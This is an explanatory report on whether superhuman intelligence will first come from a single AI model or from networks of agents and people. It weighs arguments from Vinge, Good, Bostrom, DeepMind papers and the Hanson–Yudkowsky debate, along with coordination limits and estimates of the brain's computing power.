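# Whether superhuman intelligence will come from single machines or from large computer networks, and when

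## The question and its terms

Superhuman intelligence, or superintelligence, is the ability to outperform humans by a wide margin across nearly all intellectual tasks, not only in a few fields. A well-known early attempt to say how and when it would arrive came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, named four routes:

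- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge treated the number of routes as a further reason to expect success, and his forecast did not depend on any one of them. He grouped networks and interfaces together as "intelligence amplification" because both build on human minds that already work, while an AI project has to construct a mind from scratch. His forecast leaves open whether a machine or a network is more likely to reach superhuman intelligence, and which would do so first.

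Vinge argued that the first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and he based his date largely on that trend. A correspondent had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so he committed himself to specific years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would come only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the human brain. The brain's power was in dispute, and he conceded that if the highest estimates were right, the event might never happen.

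The idea is older than Vinge's essay. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Vinge quoted the passage at length because of the argument that follows from this definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are and could design a machine better than itself. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

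### How high to set the bar

Good's standard for superhuman intelligence was the cleverest individual. That works for a machine but gives an odd result for a network. Organisations can do things that no individual could do alone, such as run a car company or staff a research institute, so by this standard networks reached superhuman intelligence long before anyone built a computer.

An online reading group ran into this problem when discussing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, the group's guide to one chapter, one participant called present-day humanity clearly superintelligent relative to individual humans, and added that Wal-Mart and South Korea have more general problem-solving power than any living person. Another argued that nothing in Good's argument requires the designer to be software, so anyone who expects an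 intelligence explosion from machines but not from companies needs to explain the difference.

Getting top marks on written intelligence tests is an even weaker standard for superhuman intelligence. Vinge guessed in 1993 that one person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing one, so by this standard superhuman intelligence may already have existed then.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, sets a far higher bar. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system roughly as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This excludes specialized systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human but does nothing else. The human comparison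 group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI has to beat this group reliably, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

That is at least a hundred thousand years of expert labour on one problem, and the machine must do better within about a year. The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because better tools make humans more capable, so the threshold would otherwise move as technology improves. In the extreme case, a group of experts could match a superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer, which experts with only 2010 technology and ten years cannot do. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference to its performance, but they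 kept the first.

A system that matched human experts in every field without exceeding them would fall short of this bar, though Genewein and colleagues allowed that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, since no single human is an expert in everything. A claim that superintelligence has arrived or is close therefore means little unless we know whom the system is supposed to outperform: one expert in each field, the best individual, or an organisation the size of a large company. The DeepMind bar is the most useful of these for comparing the two routes, because it applies equally to a machine and a network, and existing organisations do not pass it automatically. However, nobody can assemble the huge group of experts with 2010 laptops that the test requires, so all evidence about the bar has to be indirect.

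### Faster, more numerous, or better

A system can also be superhuman in different ways, and Bostrom's book separates three of them. A speed superintelligence, in the wording of EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole-brain emulation, a simulation of a person's brain on a computer. In the passage that the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, an emulation at ten thousand times biological speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it gets through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. (Eight hours times a million is a little over 900 years, so the figure is about right.)

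A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, its overall performance across many very general domains must vastly exceed that of any current cognitive system. Because the comparison is with current systems, today's companies and governments don't qualify, but the threshold rises whenever they improve. An academic field works the same way on a modest scale, with thousands of researchers dividing up a subject that none of them could cover alone. Such a system improves when it gains members or organises them better, and it does best on work that can be divided into parts. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet, which does not divide well. A person who thinks ten times faster would find the fact ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people searching in parallel would probably find it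 only a bit sooner.

The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom compares this difference in quality to the gap between humans and other animals.

Vinge had made a similar distinction two decades earlier. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that only thinks fast, and "strong superhumanity" for something more than a faster human-equivalent mind. He evidently doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach a single human insight even after living through a thousand years, though he allowed that a cleverly rewired dog mind might be different. He also complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumes the weak kind.

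These forms correspond only loosely to the routes, with speed and quality matching the machine and the collective form matching the network. A network might solve problems that none of its members could state, which would look like quality from the outside, and a fast machine might think no more deeply than the people it outpaces. Bostrom also held that each form could eventually bring about the others. If he was right, the route that succeeds first determines the date and character of the first superintelligence but does not limit what can follow.

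### Training, running and agents

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets these parameters. As Genewein and colleagues describe it, developers usually start by having the model predict text from a huge body of human writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and to solve set problems by trial and error. These stages have recently begun to use as much computation as the first one, or more. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed.

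Running a model means loading its trained parameters onto chips and computing an output for a new input. A developer pays for training once and for running the model every time somebody uses it.

The unit for both is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a computer's speed. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds) performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The distinction matters because a slow computer can complete a large training run given enough time, but it cannot run a large model quickly.

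An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps. It uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and reacts to the results. A multi-agent system contains several agents that divide a task, exchange messages or check one another's work.

### Where a machine ends and a network begins

Laboratories already build their largest "machines" as networks. To train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, a laboratory links many thousands of chips. In the simplest arrangement, groups of chips each hold a full copy of the parameters and work through different slices of the data. The groups exchange their proposed corrections over fast connections, and all apply the average before moving on, so the training produces a single set of parameters. Bostrom anticipated hardware of this general kind in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. He suggested that, because brain-like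 computation is highly parallel, a builder could connect a great number of moderately fast processors.

After training, a model's owner can copy its parameters and run as many copies as the available chips allow, so Genewein and colleagues note that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. Ngo (2020) made the same point about AGI in *AGIs as collectives*, arguing that even a developer who trains only one will have strong incentives to copy it and connect the copies so they can share what they learn. He also pointed to a possible trade-off in training between making individual AIs more intelligent and running more copies of them to teach them to cooperate.

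Ngo distinguished this kind of collective from two other systems with many parts. One is a single AGI whose modules train together on one objective. The other is a set of linked AI services, each trained for its own kind of task. The members of his collective are all generally intelligent, much alike, and able to swap roles. Joint training fits modules tightly together, so they probably cooperate more efficiently but are hard to rearrange. Members of a collective work together through norms and structures, such as the rules of a debate, which they could redesign themselves.

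A commenter on Ngo's essay doubted that there is a natural boundary between one AI and several, and proposed some ways to sharpen it. One test is whether the parts have different ultimate goals, so that they have to bargain with or outguess each other. Another is whether two sets of computers would both still pursue goals if every cable between them were cut. These tests can give different results. Two copies of the same model that serve different customers with the same aims are arguably one system by the first test and clearly two by the second.

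Superintelligence may further blur the line between machine and network, because a network could become something very like a single machine. Vinge thought strongly superhuman minds would communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, and that pieces of them could be copied and merged, so a self might grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, Bostrom wondered whether the internet could become a "virtual skull" for one unified intellect instead of the backbone of a loose collective.

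To be usable, the distinction between a machine and a network has to depend on whose output people judge, rather than on how the hardware is connected. In this report, a machine is one trained model acting as one agent, however many chips it runs on. A network is many agents or people whose joint output counts as the result. A model that spends longer thinking before it answers is still a machine. Twenty copies of it that share out a programming job and review each other's code are a network, and so is a laboratory full of scientists with chatbots. Some cases could count as either, such as a program that draws a hundred answers from one model and keeps the best. But the convention makes the comparison testable, since an experimenter can give the same task and the same amount of computation to one agent and to a group, and see which does better.

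The evidence on the two routes consists of arguments, measurements of hardware and software, tests of single AI systems, experiments with groups of agents and people, the record of networks already in use, and forecasts. Hardware trends can help estimate when superhuman intelligence will arrive, and experiments that compare a team with a single agent can help show which route will produce it, but neither kind of evidence does both.

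## Arguments that a network will get there before a single machine

In 1993 Vinge thought that a network might well come first. One of his suggestions for amplifying human intelligence was to use the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He judged that this was progressing faster than his other suggestions and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". The Singularity was his name for the upheaval that superhuman intelligence would cause. He offered little evidence beyond his belief that the computer systems of the day would have broken down under their own complexity without the help that administrators gave one another on Usenet, an early set of online discussion groups.

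More recent writers put AI agents where Vinge had people at keyboards, and their case is more detailed. It has four premises:

- Single AI systems have gaps in their abilities, or run into a ceiling.
- Different systems have different gaps, so they can cover for one another.
- Combining them is cheap.
- The combination is broad enough to count as superhuman.

If all four hold at a time when no single system is superhuman, a network gets there first.

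Drexler (2019) made an early, book-length version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services rather than as one mind-like agent. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text or recognising an image. Some services coordinate others and combine their outputs, and some develop new services, so the system can build a service for a task that no existing one covers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives a simple example in which one service supplies a model of the world, another makes plans and a third makes decisions. Together they can be very competent, although each has limited resources and pursues only a short-term goal. Drexler argued that broad services at a superintelligent level will, or readily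 could, come before agents at that level.

In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call their version of this argument the patchwork AGI hypothesis. It holds that general ability may first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, even though no single agent has it. The hypothesis concerns human-level AI, a lower target than superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues apply similar reasoning to superintelligence. Many AGI agents could form what philosophers call a group agent, such as a fully automated corporation, that acts as a single entity and solves problems none of its members could. A network would therefore reach superintelligence in two stages, and a single machine could overtake it in either.

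### The financial report

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a group of agents that can produce a financial analysis of a company, though no single member can. Agent A receives the request and organises the work. It first asks Agent B, which can search the web, to find market news and the company's official filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts key figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, works out trends from the figures and the market news. Agent A then combines the results into a readable summary.

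These four agents, however, differ mostly in their tools. One capable model with a search engine, a document reader and a place to run code can go through the same steps by itself, and many commercial agents now work this way. The example shows that a group can pool access to tools, but the network route matters only if single systems also lack abilities that no extra tool would supply.

### Whether single systems have a ceiling

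Gaps in a single model's abilities are easy to find. Each model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and has learned from a particular set of data. Tomašev and colleagues point out that models can reason at PhD level on hard problems and then make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. They also noted that most models could not yet manage software tasks that take a person three hours. The best models have since gone far beyond that. This illustrates the obvious objection that developers work hard to close the gaps they know about, so a gap in this year's models need not be a permanent limit.

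A single machine will get there first if one general model absorbs the specialists' skills faster than anyone can organise the specialists. Something like this has already happened. In 2019 Drexler used translation as his model of a service, a bounded task for a dedicated system. General-purpose language models now translate, write code and summarise documents without a separate system for each. Looking back in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler thought his abstract picture of AI development still fitted quite well, but conceded that large language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. Companies do sell AI as a collection of services, as he expected, but one model now has the skills behind many of them, which weakens the case for needing a network.

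Tomašev and colleagues give an economic reason to expect specialists to survive anyway. Frontier models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses pick a cheaper model that is good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, a specialist might still cost slightly less. Businesses would then still want many kinds of agent, along with systems that route work among them. This is a good argument that networks of agents will be common, but a weaker one that they will be the most capable systems. Price matters least on the tasks that decide whether a system is superhuman, so a firm that uses a cheap model for invoices can still use the best one for its hardest research problems.

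A limit on what single systems can do would support the network case more than any number of gaps. Genewein and colleagues discuss one possible limit, the "abstraction barrier", which they credit to co-author Alexander Lerchner. Current models learn mainly from what people have written, so they learn concepts that people have already formed. On this hypothesis, a model can recombine those concepts with superhuman speed and memory but cannot form new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's, but with scientific content only from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model would reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism to build on.

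If the barrier exists, it could keep any single AI instance at about human level. Genewein and colleagues suggest that large numbers of instances working together might still become superintelligent. But it is not clear why a group would get past the barrier, since every member would have learned from the same human concepts, and exchanging messages does not supply an ability that all of them lack. Human societies got from Newton's predecessors to general relativity, but their members could form new concepts and try them out on the world. A group limited by the barrier could still be superhuman in speed and volume, for example by testing every combination of known methods in a field. It would fall short wherever the human experts in the DeepMind definition, who would have ten years to work, needed a new idea.

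The barrier is also only a hypothesis. Genewein and colleagues list striking results from AI systems in 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, but a defender of the barrier can answer that a new theorem need not contain a new concept. Genewein and colleagues add that if the barrier exists, getting past it would require systems that form concepts from sensor data and check them against physical reality. Such experiments take time, which would slow a network as much as a single machine.

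### Whether the members' gaps differ

If single systems do keep their gaps, a network helps only to the extent that its members fail on different problems. If three agents each fail on 30% of problems and their failures are independent, all three fail on only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they always fail on the same problems, all three fail on 30%, and the extra two add nothing. In both cases, something also has to pick the right answer from the wrong ones.

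The easiest way to build a large network is to copy one model, which is a problem for the network argument because copies have the same parameters and so most of the same blind spots. Their answers vary a little because models usually generate text partly at random, and a developer can give each copy different instructions and documents. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open research question how far a group of identical language models can become more intelligent than its members. They say human groups gain from parallel work, which gets around the limits of what one person can take in, and from the diversity that comes with specialisation. In today's AI groups, specialisation is often superficial because the same generalist model plays every role, so the gains often come from parallel work alone.

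Developers could make the members more different by mixing models from several companies, or by training one copy further on medicine and another on law. Genewein and colleagues point out that this has an advantage over human training, because once a developer has produced one good specialist, it can run as many copies as it needs. Tomašev and colleagues add that the software around a model, which sets its steps and its use of tools, often suits one field at the expense of others, so agents built on similar models may still have different strengths. But models from rival companies have learned from much of the same public text, and researchers would have to measure how much their failures overlap.

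Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and argue that intelligence has always come from the interaction of different perspectives. Part of their evidence is the group's earlier study of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The study found that these chains resemble a debate in which distinct voices question, check and reconcile one another's ideas. Nobody had trained the models to do this, but the behaviour increases when developers reward a model only for correct answers. After deliberately strengthening it, the researchers concluded that it accounts for part of the models' advantage on hard problems.

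Evans and colleagues call this a "society of thought" and take it as support for the social view of intelligence. It also supports the case for a single machine, because a model that can supply its own sceptics and referees gets some of the benefit of a group while remaining one machine. A real network can add the hierarchy, division of labour and parallel discussions that a single conversation lacks. Evans and colleagues note that effective human groups have all three, and that almost nobody has applied a century of research on teams to AI reasoning.

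Evans and colleagues also argue from history that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit rather than a better individual brain. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy coordinated people over periods longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the wider economy, so the system was in practice more intelligent than he was. Evans and colleagues infer that the next leap will come from mixed societies of people and AI agents, and they consider the idea of a single titanic mind almost certainly wrong.

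These precedents come from societies that could only improve their organisation, since nobody could double a scribe's memory or make him think a thousand times faster. AI developers can enlarge or redesign a model within months. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that because AI systems can quickly change their own code and design, improvements to the individual could matter much more for them than they have for humans since our species appeared. So while the historical record is good evidence that organisation adds a great deal, it is weak evidence that organisation will add more than a better individual would.

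### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spent much of late 2008 arguing over a closely related question, whether one project would suddenly outgrow the rest of the world or growth in AI would spread over a whole economy. They called the sudden version "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's definition of foom as an increase in an AI's intelligence, in one place and over weeks or hours, that leaves it far smarter than anything else around.

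Hanson doubted that a small group could improve its way to dominance, mainly because he thought good tools depend on thousands of small insights, usually accumulated across a large community of builders and users, rather than on a few key ideas. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and use those to build still better ones. Engelbart led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. If any small group could have improved its way to dominance, this one had an excellent chance. But its tools never made it radically more productive, even at making tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

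Hanson found the same pattern in larger changes. Other peoples copied the first farmers and intermarried with them. Edinburgh gained something from being early to the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world, because the early industrial regions needed one another's goods and their rivals could copy them. He expected leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on suppliers to keep any leader's advantage in AI modest as well. He still saw a small chance that Yudkowsky was right, and thought it worth having people work on that possibility.

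Yudkowsky thought AI depended more on a few deep insights. He pictured a small team in a basement combining its own discoveries with published research to build an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He expected this to happen within one project mainly because AI projects barely traded with one another. They tended to write their own code and used very little of what other projects' systems had learned, much as a species shares genes only within itself. A project that worked alone would therefore lose far less than a country that stopped trading. He preferred to cite the rise of human intelligence as a precedent, since one lineage displaced its rivals.

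Later events have counted against parts of both views. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought that Yudkowsky had greatly overrated clever algorithms compared with using more resources, and today's leading models do come from companies that buy enormous numbers of chips. But the same comment supports Yudkowsky's point about trade. Developers can train one language model on another's output, but there seems to be no good way for two models to exchange what they know directly. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be simulations of particular human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that this now looks less likely, since machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading, and that the researcher Paul Christiano has replaced Hanson as the main defender of gradual growth.

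The debate does not settle which route comes first, because where progress happens does not determine what form the result takes. An economy of cooperating firms could produce one dominant model, and an isolated laboratory could run a million copies of its model as a network. Hanson's thousands of small insights favour a network only if they stay spread over many systems, and they favour a single machine if they all end up as training data for one model.

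### What it costs to combine agents

Tomašev and colleagues give several reasons to think AI agents will cooperate more efficiently than people. Agents can exchange information very quickly, and agents that are copies of one model are less likely to have conflicting aims. A coordinating agent can also deal with every member directly, so the group needs fewer layers of management. Genewein and colleagues similarly suggest that an AGI chief executive could more or less literally talk to every employee.

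Common standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, make it even easier for agents to connect to tools and pass work to one another. Tomašev and colleagues think that such standards may matter as much as the agents' own skills, but concede that the date when a network reaches general ability depends on them. With electricity and information technology, measured productivity fell at first while firms reorganised, and the large gains came later. If agents remain hard to deploy, the network stays sparse and general ability arrives late, but if deployment becomes almost effortless, the network could grow dense very quickly.

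Even if communication cost nothing, adding agents would have limited effect on speed. Suppose that N agents can share a fraction p of a job, and that the rest consists of steps that have to follow one another. If one agent needs one unit of time for the whole job, the sequential part still takes 1 − p, and the shared part takes p/N. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

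Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, limits how much faster a job gets done when more agents share it. If agents can share 95% of the work, 1,000 of them finish about 19.6 times as fast as one. No number of agents can finish more than 20 times as fast, because the remaining 5% still takes a twentieth of the original time.

| Share of the work that agents can divide | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
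|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

Coordination can make the results worse than those in the table. Suppose a job needs 1,000 hours from one agent, a group can share 950 of those hours, and a coordinator spends six minutes reading each member's report. A hundred agents then finish in about 70 hours: 50 for the sequential steps, 9.5 for the shared work and 10 for reading reports. A thousand agents take about 151 hours, because reading reports now takes 100. The coordinator's direct contact with every member, which looked like an advantage, has become the bottleneck. A layer of managers would reduce the delay, which is presumably one reason human organisations have them.

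There are two good replies. First, large groups tend to take on large jobs. If the sequential part stays at 50 hours while the divisible part grows to 950,000, a single agent would need more than a century, but a thousand agents would finish in 1,100 hours, including the 100 for reading reports. Screening millions of molecules for a new drug can be divided this way, but a proof in which every step depends on the one before cannot. Second, Amdahl's law concerns speed, not ability. In the financial report, Agent C waits for Agent B and Agent D waits for both, so the group saves hardly any time, and any benefit would come from completing work that a single agent could not.

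However, speed matters under DeepMind's definition of superintelligence. A superintelligence has to do in about a year what tens of thousands of experts do in ten years, and those experts already work in parallel. If the longest chain of dependent steps takes a human-speed worker more than a year, no number of human-speed AI agents can finish in time. They would also have to work faster or find a shorter chain. A network therefore needs some of the improvements that would also help a single machine.

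Errors are another problem. The financial report involves five steps: Agent A divides the work, the other three agents each do their part, and Agent A writes it up. If each step goes right 95% of the time and nobody catches mistakes, the whole report is right about 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). To catch mistakes, Agent A needs some knowledge of accounting, for example to notice that Agent C has copied the wrong line from a balance sheet. Tomašev and colleagues think that a patchwork might become general quite suddenly when someone introduces a smarter organiser. But if the network needs an organiser that can divide, assign and judge work in every field, then when it succeeds depends on progress in single systems.

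A network may not have to wait for a brilliant organiser, because a market can coordinate specialists without anyone who understands the whole. Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents could buy skills from one another, with prices directing work to whichever agent does it best. Somebody would still have to judge whether the work was worth paying for, but checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

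The most serious difficulty may be that models with varied abilities are harder to combine. Copies of one model are easy to combine, and according to Genewein and colleagues they can even share what they learn by averaging the corrections to their parameters, but they all have the same gaps. Models that really differ can fill one another's gaps, but they have to communicate through messages and outputs, and their estimates of one another's strengths may be wrong. Supporters of the network route need groups that are varied enough to be worth combining and similar enough to combine easily, and none of the arguments so far proves that many such groups are possible.

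### Whether the combination is superhuman

A network can qualify as superintelligent in principle. *AI as IA* (2025), which discusses AI as a means of enhancing human abilities, quotes Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and his remark that it is "noncommittal about how the superintelligence is implemented". But the definition requires performance far beyond humans in virtually all domains, so a network that achieves this only in finance would not qualify.

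Vinge's analogy of the dog's mind raises a deeper doubt about networks. Running a dog's mind faster would probably not give it a human insight, and adding more dogs seems no better, since a million of them would not work out a theorem together. Similarly, if none of a million AI agents can take a necessary step in an argument, adding another million may not help.

Human organisations are a counterexample to the dog analogy, since a research institute can handle problems that would defeat any single polymath. This is probably because people can put a partial result into words, and a colleague can understand it, check it and build on it. Dogs cannot do this for a theorem, so adding more dogs does not help. Language models can both write and read partial results, which puts them closer to people than to dogs. The analogy is therefore a poor argument against AI collectives in general, but it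 does suggest that their members must be able to understand, check and build on each other's partial results.

It may still apply to particular steps. Organisations exceed their members most clearly in the breadth and volume of what they do. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm, hunt or gather to survive. Society fed him, educated him and supplied the earlier physics, but a crowd of people who each understood a tenth of the problem might not have replaced him. If superhuman science depends on insights that no human-level mind can have, a network of human-level agents may not reach them however well it divides the work.

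Vinge's exception for a rewired dog mind leaves open the possibility that organisation could make a group more intelligent, just as rewiring could make a brain more intelligent. He expected a strongly superhuman intelligence to be a "Society of Mind" with some very competent parts, using the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a mind made up of many simpler processes. Genewein and colleagues consider millions or billions of human-level systems that each run orders of magnitude faster than today, and find it hard to deny that this would be superintelligence. They are probably right, but their systems are also faster, so the example does not show whether numbers alone would be enough.

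Bostrom considered this route less promising than Vinge did. In *Superintelligence* he wrote that better networks and organisations might eventually produce a weak form of superintelligence, but that they would more likely help by making humanity better at solving intellectual problems, presumably including the problem of building AI. He allowed that the internet might become intelligent, but found it more plausible that this would result from many people's improvements over many years than from a spontaneous awakening. He also noted that this scenario merges with the AI route. His doubts apply mainly to networks of people with better tools, so they do not carry over directly to groups whose members are capable AI models.

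Including people in the network also complicates the claim. Vinge's network included its users from the start, and Evans and colleagues likewise expect mixed groups in which one person directs many agents or one agent serves many people. Tomašev and colleagues concede that human participation arguably makes the patchwork hypothesis trivial, since a collective that includes people may easily reach AGI or even superintelligence. They reply that the important thing is who is in charge. They count a mixed collective as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the agents set the objectives, coordinate the work, and hire people only for narrow expert tasks or physical jobs.

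That distinction is reasonable for questions of control but less useful for measuring intelligence. A collective that hires an expert whenever its agents get stuck may be relying on people for the abilities it lacks. A fairer test is to remove the people and measure how much performance falls. If it collapses, the collective is closer to a well-equipped company. Companies already exist, so the claim that such a network will come first is hardly a prediction.

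It may also be hard to tell when a network has reached superhuman intelligence. A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a network of agents from many firms may have no owner and no release date. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They accept that the change may be gradual. A network could therefore come first without anyone noticing, and a machine that passed its tests later would be wrongly credited as the first.

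### How far argument alone can go

This kind of reasoning can show that a network could reach superintelligence, since groups do outperform their members and no sensible definition of superintelligence excludes a group. It can also identify what a network would need: members that fail in different ways, work that can be divided, efficient and accurate hand-offs, and a reliable way to recognise a good answer. It also gives a modest reason to expect the network first. Any network can include the best machine of its day and adopt that machine's answers, so apart from its running costs, a well-organised network should never do much worse than the best machine.

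But a slight lead may mean very little. Suppose single systems double on some measure of capability every six months. A network that doubles the performance of its best member is half a year ahead of them. One that adds 10% is less than a month ahead, and in practice nobody could tell which had come first. The four premises don't specify the size of that gain or the rate at which single machines improve, and without both numbers the argument can't establish a date or a meaningful lead. Experiments with teams of agents can measure the gain, while the rate of improvement depends mainly on how fast computer hardware and software are advancing.

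## Measurements of computer hardware

If a brain does a fixed amount of computing, the hardware trend behind Vinge's dates would eventually produce machines that match it. Vinge called this point hardware parity, when a computer performs as many useful operations per second as a human brain. A computer's speed is easy to look up, but estimates of the brain's speed still differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

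### How much computing a brain does

One way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count signals. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gave this method the most weight. He wrote the report for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. A brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, which send one another short electrical pulses through roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. Carlsmith reasoned that an event inside a neuron affects what the brain can do only if it changes the signals the neuron sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the neuron's chemistry.

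Suppose a brain has 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and its average neuron fires once every two seconds. Then 10¹⁴ pulses arrive at synapses every second. If a computer needs 10 operations to work out the effect of each pulse, simulating the synapses takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Working out when each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons fires, at 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, adds 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, for a total of about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

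All of these inputs are uncertain. Carlsmith thought the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, and he allowed 1 to 100 operations per arriving pulse, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He considered it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that a machine would need more than 10²¹. One very detailed model of a single neuron suggests a figure near 10²¹ for the whole brain. But a well-designed machine might need less than 10¹³, because neurons are noisy and partly redundant, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch.

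Another method is to find a program that does the same job as one part of the brain, then scale its computing requirement up to the whole brain. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. By his account, the retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina takes 10 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

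In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the early 1970s he estimated the brain's computing power by comparing its switching operations with those in circuits, and got 10¹² operations per second. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10¹⁴. The last tenfold increase came entirely from the change in scaling rule, since his figure for the retina had not changed.

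Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina can anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting, as Carlsmith pointed out. Neural networks that predict its output more fully need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, which scales up to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. He gave these figures little weight because the networks may use far more computation than the task requires. He also made an estimate from the visual cortex, using a program that classifies images. His middle estimate was 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but it depended on guesses he called "very made-up" about how much of the cortex does comparable work.

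Work since 2020 has not narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, within a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and states that the question has no canonical answer. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 6.2 × 10¹⁸ by one method and a range of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ by another. That range is probably too high, because it assumes that neurons fire as fast as they physically can, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, whereas Carlsmith assumes an average of at most once a second.

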